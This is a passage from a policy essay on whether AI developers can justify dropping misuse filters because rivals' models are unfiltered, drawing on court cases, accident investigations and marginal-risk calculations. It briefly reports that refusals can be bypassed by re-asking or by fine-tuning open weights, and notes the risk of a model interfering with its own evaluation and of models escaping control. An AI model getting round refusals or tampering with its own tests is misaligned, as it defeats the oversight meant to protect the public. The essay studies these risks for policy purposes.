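| Shell, 2024 | Reversal of that order | A study of Enron, and the fact that most of the fuel was resold | Order set aside, mainly for other reasons |
| *WildEarth Guardians* | A new analysis of four coal leases | None that supported full replacement | New analysis required |
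| *Gloucester Resources* | Permission for a new coal mine | Not enough to show that another mine would replace it | Permission refused |
| *Coast and Country* | Refusal of a new coal mine | A finding that power stations would burn the same amount of coal | Finding upheld |

The burden of proof explains some of the difference. In *Gloucester Resources*, the company wanted permission to do something harmful, so it had to support its prediction with evidence. In the Shell appeal, Milieudefensie wanted the court to constrain a company, so it had to show that the constraint would help. A developer that cited a rival's model in its defence under section 40 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act would be in a similar position to the mining company, and gaps in the evidence would count against it.

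The form of the order also matters, because Shell could meet a percentage target in a way that changed nothing. A badly designed AI rule would have the same fault. If a regulator told a developer to halve the number of dangerous requests its model answers, the developer could close its cheapest service and let those users go to an unfiltered competitor. A rule requiring a filter on every service would prevent the developer from complying just by sending its riskiest customers away. Some users might still leave, but the filter would protect against misuse by those who stayed.

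A seller is also easier to replace than a producer, and the AI industry has both. A cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model is in much the same position as Shell's trading arm. If it turns a customer away, another host can offer the identical model within minutes. The cloud company therefore has a fairly strong substitution argument, at least if other hosts do accept such customers.

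A developer that trains a model with a dangerous new ability is more like a company opening a new oil or gas field, because nobody can use the ability until the developer creates it. Publishing the weights also creates something like the lock-in that worried the Dutch court, since people can keep and run their copies for years at little cost. Rivals may well develop the same ability later, but the developer can't cite a model that doesn't exist yet as the reason its filter is useless today.

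### Why the economics of oil do not settle the matter

The court's reasoning in *WildEarth Guardians* depended on scarcity, so critics of AI developers can't use the case to show that assuming full substitution is always irrational. A downloadable model isn't scarce. If a thousand people leave a filtered service and download a free model, the next person can still download it for free. They may raise the price of computing very slightly, but not enough to stop anyone who wants a few pages of instructions.

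Something else must therefore keep substitution partial in AI. The rival's model may give worse answers or need expensive hardware, or someone who has been refused may give up or not know that the rival's model exists. These reasons are plausible, but none follows from supply and demand, so a developer's critics need evidence as much as the developer does. The estimate of 0.2 to 0.6 is for oil and can't be used to estimate how many would-be attackers change models.

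Delay also matters more in AI than in the Enron case. A three-month gap before other traders replace a company's oil sales makes almost no difference to the climate, because emissions dip only briefly. But if attackers have to wait three months for an unprotected model, software companies can use that time to fix weaknesses the model would have found. A safeguard can therefore prevent harm even if rivals eventually make it useless.

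### Questions for an AI developer

A developer that wants to leave out a safeguard because of a rival's model should be able to answer four questions about that model.

| Question | Evidence that supports the developer | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it as capable? | It gives equal help with the dangerous task in the same tests | It scores well on general benchmarks but fails at the hardest steps |
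| Is it as easy to use? | Anyone can use it cheaply through a website | It needs costly hardware or specialist skills |
| Is it available now? | People can already download it or subscribe | The rival has only announced it |
| Is it likely to stay available? | Many people have copies of the weights | It runs only on the rival's servers |

Capability is the most important of these and the easiest to get wrong. Two models with similar scores on general benchmarks can differ greatly in how well they correct a failed laboratory procedure. The developer should also test the rival's model as an attacker would use it, perhaps after extra training, which could make an open-weight model more dangerous than its published version.

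Ease of use affects which attackers would switch to another model. If a filter stops both a state-backed group that runs large models on its own computers and a teenager who only tries chatbots, the developer could have a good argument that the group would switch but a poor argument that the teenager would.

Asking whether the model is already available resembles Preston's distinction between a definite project and a hypothetical one. OpenAI's clause also covers a rival's unreleased model, which counts as hypothetical under that distinction.

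Whether a rival's unfiltered model will stay available depends mostly on who controls it. A rival that runs a closed model can add a filter next week, or a government can order it to. A developer that has dropped its own filter would then be the unfiltered supplier that others cite as their excuse. It should at least promise to restore the filter if that happens. Nobody can recall open weights, so a developer that points to a rival's open-weight model has a stronger argument than Gloucester Resources did.

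GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, is available now and will remain so. Running it privately is harder than using a chatbot, though a hosting company could remove most of that difficulty. But it was some months behind the leading American models of its time. A developer whose model was no more capable than GLM-5.2 could make a serious substitution argument about biological misuse, if it had tested both models. The developer of one of those leading models could make the argument only for tasks that GLM-5.2 performs equally well, and would still need its filter for the rest.

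## Accident investigations: the Boeing 737 MAX and other cases of competitive and schedule pressure

Courts usually hear about competition from a company defending itself. Accident investigators, by contrast, are trying to find out why people left out a precaution, and a rival or a deadline is often part of the answer. They can also read the emails and contracts that show the pressure.

The fullest account of this kind is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Two of these airliners had crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The report followed an 18-month investigation of Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its judgements may be partisan,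 but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own records.

### How a rival's aircraft became a design constraint

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines expected to be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. Boeing wasn't worried at first. James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft division, told employees in January 2011 that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft instead of putting new engines on the 737.

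That spring, the head of American Airlines phoned Boeing's chief executive. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, an updated 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that the update would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a completely new aircraft.

That decision was not unsafe in itself. The trouble came from Boeing's promise that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training, which made the plane easier to sell. In a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.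 The chief project engineer told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

The new engines were larger and sat differently on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. But a new system might lead the FAA to require more training, so in June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to their minutes, emphasising its novelty might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

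In 2013 a Boeing engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, a safety feature that calculates the aircraft's speed so that pilots can check it against the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training, which Boeing wanted to avoid.

MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable if that sensor failed. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test result in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or pilots.

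In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft's tail at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

That August the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training for pilots moving to the MAX and estimated that it would take about two hours. On both flights that crashed, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS did this more than 20 times.

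Competition explains only part of this. The committee also blamed mistaken assumptions about pilots, Boeing's secrecy and weak FAA oversight. Airbus also didn't force Boeing to rely on a single sensor. After the crashes, Boeing decided to use both sensors and recommended simulator training, so it could evidently sell the aircraft with these precautions.

Boeing's objective of avoiding simulator training seems to have been a poor bargain. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. At the British regulator's 2008 value for preventing a death, avoiding those deaths would be worth about £4.8 billion. That is many times what Boeing might have owed Southwest, even before applying any disproportion factor. Other airlines would also have had training costs, and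 simulator training might not have prevented every crash. But relying on both sensors would have removed much of the danger more cheaply.

An important limit of the comparison with AI is that Airbus put pressure on Boeing with a more efficient aircraft, not by leaving out a safeguard that Boeing had to pay for. The case shows how a company can respond badly to ordinary competition, but Boeing couldn't have argued, as AI developers do, that its rival had gained a cost advantage by skipping a precaution.

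### Three accidents with less competition in them

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its left wing during launch. NASA had no commercial rival, but it had to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 2004. Its leaders believed that the White House and Congress were judging the agency by whether it met that deadline.

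The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement". A few months before the accident, foam had hit another shuttle during launch. According to the board, the goal of launching the space station's Node 2 module on schedule encouraged managers to keep flying. During *Columbia*'s last flight, managers set aside engineers' worries about the wing because they believed foam couldn't hurt the shuttle and because they needed to stay on schedule.

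Managers may not notice or admit to such pressure. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager had denied there was any schedule pressure, while ordinary workers all said there was a lot.

BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico was late and over budget when gas from it exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. In *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill listed choices that had increased the risk of a blowout while potentially saving time. For example, BP used six centralisers, which keep the pipe in the middle of the well so that cement can surround it evenly, although its contractor's modelling had called for 21. BP also sent home a crew that could have tested the cement.

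The commission said the companies' choices had clearly saved time and money, "whether purposeful or not". Its chief counsel said during the inquiry that he had not seen anyone consciously put money ahead of safety. At Boeing, by contrast, employees had written down why they wanted to play down MCAS.

The clearest case of an instruction to hurry is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. Mr Justice Sheen's formal investigation found that closing the doors took less than three minutes and an officer could have waited to see it done, but officers always felt under pressure to leave as soon as loading finished. A manager at Zeebrugge had written a memo telling staff to put pressure on the first officer if he was too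 slow, and to aim to sail 15 minutes early.

A company director told the investigation that the memo was only meant to motivate people, but Sheen did not accept this. Captains had also asked for bridge lights to show whether the doors were closed, but managers treated the idea as a joke. The company fitted such lights to its similar ships within days of the disaster.

### A cause that managers have to control

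All these investigators treated pressure as part of the explanation for the accident, but none treated it as an excuse for the missing precaution. They expected the organisation to manage the pressure. The *Columbia* board accepted that deadlines were a useful management tool, but recommended that NASA regularly check whether it was taking on extra risk to meet them, and whether that risk was acceptable. The Deepwater Horizon commission called the blowout a failure of management and criticised BP for not properly assessing the risks of late changes to its plans.

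An accident investigator who calls competition a cause may mean only that the accident would have been less likely without it. Such a finding is not a legal ruling, and many investigators have no power to decide whether conduct was excusable. The international rules for aviation, for instance, make preventing accidents the only objective of an investigation and exclude assigning blame.

Sheen did have to judge individuals, so his decisions are more useful here. He found the ferry's officers at serious fault despite the pressure on them, and suspended the captain's certificate for one year and the chief officer's for two. He also blamed the company, which he said was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, so the officers' mistakes did not excuse the managers who had pressured them.

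In a 2014 civil ruling on the Deepwater Horizon spill, the American judge Carl Barbier found BP grossly negligent and counted its desire to save time and money against it. The British rule that a company's finances do not lower the standard it must meet leads to much the same result.

### The legal outcome for Boeing

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. At the same time, prosecutors agreed to defer the case and drop it if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct.

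The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts that in May 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by not running a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud, but in May 2025 it made a new agreement not to prosecute. Under the new agreement, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and safety measures. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant and would not have an independent monitor.

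Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, even though he agreed with victims' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal. The families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit found that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

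Boeing has accepted liability in lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash, so juries have only had to decide how much it should pay. Fortune (2026) reports that one jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of a 24-year-old passenger in May 2026, after another awarded $28.45 million in November 2025. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that payments were about to start from a separate $444.5 million fund for the estates of all 346 victims.

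No court in these cases accepted competition from Airbus as an excuse, but none had to rule on it, because Boeing admitted the conduct in the criminal case and accepted liability in the civil ones. Competitive pressure would have been a poor defense to the fraud charge anyway, since it gave Boeing's employees a possible motive to mislead the FAA.

### Whether hindsight exaggerates the pressure

A good objection to learning from accidents in this way is that nearly every large project has a deadline or a competitor, and most don't end in disaster. For example, three years after the *Columbia* accident, *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described the agency as again under dangerous pressure to fly, with a redesigned fuel tank at the launch site before engineers had finished testing it. The shuttle *Discovery* flew that July and returned safely.

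An invented example shows the problem. Two industries each run 1,000 projects and have ten disasters, nine of them on projects under heavy pressure.

| | Projects under pressure | Disasters among them | Other projects | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First industry | 800 | 9 (1.1%) | 200 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Second industry | 900 | 9 (1.0%) | 100 | 1 (1.0%) |

An investigator who studied only the disasters would find pressure in 90% of them in both industries, even though pressure roughly doubles the risk in the first industry and doesn't affect it in the second. Even in the first, almost 99% of the pressured projects avoid disaster. We therefore can't infer from four famous accidents how much competition raises the chance of a disaster.

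Knowing the outcome also distorts how people read the evidence. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the outcome they were given as more likely than the others did, and mostly didn't realise that knowing it had influenced them. After a crash, an email about saving a day can look sinister even though thousands like it led to no accident.

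The best protection against this is to rely on what people knew and wrote beforehand. Boeing had the ten-second test result six years before the first crash, and the ferry's captains asked for warning lights before their ship capsized. In November 2016, almost two years before the first crash, Boeing also surveyed the employees who checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But 90% felt comfortable raising such pressure with their managers.

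The objection is also weaker against a legal duty than against a claim about causes. A regulator has to ask whether a particular precaution was worth taking given what the company knew, and a precaution can be well worth taking against a 1% risk. The regulator doesn't have to show that pressure usually leads to disaster. A long run of safe projects may even make managers too confident, as NASA's were after earlier foam strikes had done no serious harm.

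Evidence that an AI developer rushed its testing is therefore a reason to check which tests it left out, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

### Pressure on AI safety testing

The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) gives the most direct evidence of shorter testing. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it had become less thorough as the company tried to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months.

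OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible, because a test that once took people weeks can take a computer an afternoon. But automated tests mainly find problems that somebody has already thought to test for, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that other problems take time to find. METR, which also tested o3 before its release, warned that it had done its testing in a relatively short time and that the model might be capable of more than the results showed.

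The closest parallel with Boeing is an allegation about GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that it had moved the model's launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, and had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI denied that it was responsible for his death.

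Employees had earlier given the Washington Post a similar account of the testing (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*). One said the company had planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. If the allegation is right, a competitor's schedule determined how much time OpenAI had for testing, much as Airbus's aircraft led to Boeing's training objective. Showing that more testing would have prevented the harm would still require separate evidence.

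Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish any safety information about the model until roughly three weeks later. Google called the early release experimental, but the public could already use it. The delay is weaker evidence than the reports about OpenAI, because Google may have run the tests on time and only published the results late.

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to fix problems in the software that tested the model. The disclosure appeared in the model's system card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could interfere with its own evaluation. It didn't say that this had happened, or that competition had caused the time pressure.

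Employees' accounts vary. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote on resigning in February 2026 that staff there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he did not describe a particular safeguard that the company had dropped. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, said the company built a major coding product in seven weeks but also had many people working on safety, more than outsiders might think. People who leave a company are not representative of its staff, and those who leave unhappy are more likely to make the news.

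Developers can also resist the pressure, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in.

No leading AI developer seems to have named its schedule or competitors as a cause in a published incident report. OpenAI's account of a 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, comes fairly close to the subject. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because other tests and users' reactions were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, but did not say whether a deadline had made it harder to stop and investigate.

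That silence is weak evidence that there was no pressure. Developers mostly investigate their own incidents and choose what to publish, whereas the House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Much of what it learned about the training objective came from internal emails and minutes that Boeing would have had little reason to publish. If the *Columbia* board had relied only on managers' accounts, it would have concluded that NASA was under no schedule pressure.

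## A worked calculation: what a safeguard achieves when unprotected models exist

Accident investigators can show why a company left out a safeguard, but they don't measure how much harm a filter still prevents when attackers can use another model, and the small-effect argument depends on that amount. A short calculation, using illustrative sums of money and switching rates, shows how completely attackers would have to switch to other models before a developer is excused for leaving out the filter.

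Suppose a filter prevents expected harm worth B a year from the developer's own model. A share d of the people it blocks move to an unprotected model, and c is how much that model helps them compared with the developer's. If it helps them half as much, c is 0.5. The harm that comes back through the other model is B × d × c, so the fall in total risk is

B(1 − dc).

Suppose B is £400 million and the filter costs £100 million a year. If half the blocked users switch to a model that is 60% as useful, dc is 0.3 and the filter still reduces total risk by £280 million. If nearly all of them switch to a model that is nearly as useful, dc might be 0.95, and the filter then reduces total risk by only £20 million, a fifth of its cost.

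| dc | Fall in total risk | Ratio of cost to benefit | Required at a disproportion factor of 1? | At 3? | At 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | £280 million | 0.36 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | £80 million | 1.25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.95 | £20 million | 5 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.98 | £8 million | 12.5 | No | No | No |

With these figures, the developer must keep the filter until dc exceeds 0.75 at a factor of 1, 0.917 at a factor of 3, or 0.975 at a factor of 10. Unless the other model is better than the developer's own, d and c must both exceed 0.975 to pass the last threshold. If 90% of blocked users switch to a model that is 90% as useful, dc is 0.81, which passes only the first threshold. If the filter cost only £10 million a year, the developer would have to keep it until dc exceeded 0.975 even at a factor of 1.

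Small errors in estimating dc can also change the result. At a factor of 3, a developer may leave the filter out if it estimates dc at 0.95, but must install the filter if it estimates 0.90. HSE expects duty holders to test their assumptions in this way, particularly when they use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against a measure. Developers probably cannot estimate dc so precisely. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that they struggle to assess even their own models.

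All this assumes that total risk is the right measure. If the law counts only the developer's own risk, as the wording of the British statute suggests, the developer must weigh £100 million against the full £400 million.

### How long an ability stays exclusive

An equally capable unprotected model usually arrives some time after the protected one. Suppose dc is 0.3 at release, because the unprotected alternatives are weaker, and rises to 0.95 three months later, when an equally capable one appears. The filter then prevents £70 million of harm in the first three months and £15 million in the remaining nine months of the year, for a total of £85 million. The ratio of cost to benefit is about 1.18.

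| When an unprotected equal appears | Fall in total risk over the year | Ratio of cost to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | £20 million | 5 |
| After 2 months | £63 million | 1.58 |
| After 3 months | £85 million | 1.18 |
| After 6 months | £150 million | 0.67 |
| After 7 months | £172 million | 0.58 |

The filter passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if the developer's lead lasts about 3.7 months. If the factor is 3, a lead of less than three weeks is enough.

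Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated the real gap from an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi's weights had already been out for 29 of those days, so the relevant gap for this calculation, from the closed model to its open-weight equal, was 64 days. That makes the filter worth about £66 million, compared with roughly £85 million for the full 93 days, or about three months. Gaps vary a lot, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out.

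The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates it at six to seven months. With a gap that long, the filter would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), reports that the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the group's cyber index, against 171 for the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

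The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly smaller gap with an earlier model, GLM-5.2. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

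It isn't clear that open-weight models are catching up in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. A developer that measured c on public benchmarks might therefore overestimate its rival.

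None of these figures is for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

The table also assumes that the developer keeps one model for a year, but leading developers replace theirs more often. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 reached their scores 84 days apart. If a developer releases a stronger model every three months and unprotected models are three months behind, no unprotected model ever matches the developer's newest one. The filter on the newest model then keeps most of its value all year, so the small-effect argument would apply mainly to the developer's older models.

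### How easily people can switch

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of d, the share of blocked users who move to another model. Most of the evidence is about how hard it would be for them to move, and for someone with technical skill it looks easy. AISI notes that people with access to a model's weights can often undo the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals simply by asking again a few times. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that SaferAI gave it.

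Open-weight models can also be cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was less capable. Some attackers have already chosen open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

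Attackers may switch less often than this suggests. Williams and colleagues explain that misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt that attackers always know about the other model, and think switching is probably easy in most cases but not all. An attacker may also stay with a famous model even if an obscure one would be more useful.

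They think attackers probably gain something from combining models, which the formula leaves out. Suppose every blocked user switches to a model that is 60% as useful, so the formula gives the filter a value of £160 million. If attackers could do 30% more harm with both models than with the developer's alone, removing the filter would raise the harm from 60% to 130% of the original £400 million. The filter would then be worth £280 million.

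Counting users can also overstate a filter's value. Suppose that ten skilled people among 100 blocked users account for 90% of the expected harm. If those ten switch to a model that is 90% as useful and the other 90 give up, only a tenth of the users have switched, but 81% of the harm has returned. The filter is then worth £76 million, not the £364 million calculated from a headcount. A developer should therefore weight d by how dangerous each group is, which requires knowing more about its worst users than how many requests were refused.

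The release of GLM-5.3's weights in 2026 was a partial test of how much harm follows when an unprotected model catches up. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos, its powerful cyber model, in April, because GLM-5.3 was about as capable and little had visibly changed in the month after its release. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisited that argument after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. Lambert still largely held to the argument, but was nervous.

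Both sides can find support in an experiment that Epoch AI published that month. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

If unprotected models turn out to do little harm, B was set too high. That would be a good reason to drop an expensive filter, but it differs from the substitution argument, because the filter would not have been worth its cost even if every rival had one.

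### Where marginal-risk analysis came from

The formula is a simple form of marginal-risk analysis, which became prominent in a debate about whether developers should publish model weights. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), suggested comparing the risk of open models with that of closed models or existing technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) then developed this into a six-step method. The analyst identifies a threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend itself, and states the uncertainties.

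Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but considerable risk in faked sexual images of real people. For software flaws, they assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that the balance between them would not change dramatically. That finding needs revisiting now that an open-weight model can write working browser attacks.

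They asked whether publishing weights adds danger beyond that of closed models or a web search. They did not propose that a company could weaken its safeguards because a rival had none. They also warned that the method was not a complete guide to release decisions, partly because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits.

Developers have since applied the idea to competitors' models. By October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their models' risk with that of rivals' models. Microsoft, for example, considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as open-weight models.

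A more cautious use of such comparisons is to decide how much testing a release needs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well below that level. This seems sensible, because a model that adds no new ability is less likely to cause a new kind of disaster. The framework also cautions that a comparison made at the time of release can't determine how much harm will follow.

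Other industries also compare risks, but against a better baseline than the unprotected rival an AI developer might cite. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the art, so a railway company that follows it has to match good existing systems. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

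### Rising baselines and rivals who cite each other

If developers measure each model against the best one already available, total risk can grow in small steps, much as it could under OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this growth could be exponential. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, points out that a developer can also make each increase look smaller by releasing models more often.

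The obvious remedy is a fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biological capability. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether their baselines include existing AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that fixed standards could hold back a developer whose competitors are less careful, but acknowledges that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep".

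A fixed baseline shows how dangerous models have become, while a current one helps estimate what a filter would change today. A developer that reports only the current comparison leaves out the increase in danger that its own earlier releases contributed to. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly avoid this by covering both marginal and absolute risk.

Another problem arises when two developers each cite the other's unfiltered model as a reason not to filter their own. Suppose each model is responsible for £400 million of expected harm a year, no third model is available, and a perfect filter would cost either developer £100 million. While one model remains unfiltered, dc is 0.95 for people blocked by the other.

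| Filters in place | Harm remaining | What the latest filter prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | £800 million | |
| One | £780 million | £20 million |
| Two | £0 | £780 million |

Before either developer installs a filter, each can truthfully say that its own would cost five times what it would save. Yet the two filters together would cost £200 million and prevent £800 million of harm. Once one developer has a filter, the other no longer has this excuse, because its own filter would stop both its original users and those who had switched to it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to.

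A developer in this position shouldn't treat its rival's conduct as fixed. It could offer to install a filter if the rival does the same, or ask a regulator to require both developers to install one. Neither would achieve much if an equally capable open-weight model were already available.

### Risks that substitution hardly affects

The formula was designed to model people who want harmful help and will look for it elsewhere. Nobody looks for a model that escapes human control, so d is zero for that risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that marginal risk works somewhat differently for loss of control because there is no baseline. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis.

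Rivals can still reduce the value of such a precaution, because it doesn't help if another company's model causes the same catastrophe. The reduction is slight in the earlier example, where each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing one. But if each had an independent 50% chance, a developer that eliminated its own risk would achieve only about 6% of the benefit it would have achieved if it were the only developer. A commenter on the LessWrong essay made a similar point with a scenario in which two developers already created an 86.4% chance of doom and a third added less than three percentage points. To use this excuse, a developer would have to believe that its rivals were very likely to cause a catastrophe, and that belief would be a much stronger argument for stopping everyone than for dropping its own precautions.

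Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. In that case, rivals' carelessness could make preventing one escape more valuable.

Theft of a model's weights is a more mixed case. Thieves who can't break into one developer may try another, though a second theft takes work and can fail, unlike a free download. But they gain little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is already public. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework reflects this by allowing weaker security for a model whose abilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker protection.

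A leading developer can't use that reasoning for its best model, because no public model yet matches it. If thieves published that model's weights, other developers could cite the existence of an unprotected model that capable as a reason to drop their filters.

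## Misuse filters: what one developer's safeguard does for the rest of the industry

The calculation so far mostly treats other developers' safeguards as fixed. But a developer that installs a filter may make its rivals more likely to install one, for example by showing that it works or what it costs. This influence could make a filter worthwhile even if its direct effect on total risk is small. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, introduced in May 2025, are a good test case.

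### What Anthropic deployed

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with real-time classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous material. The ASL-3 standard covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). To train the classifiers, Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and taught language models to tell them apart.

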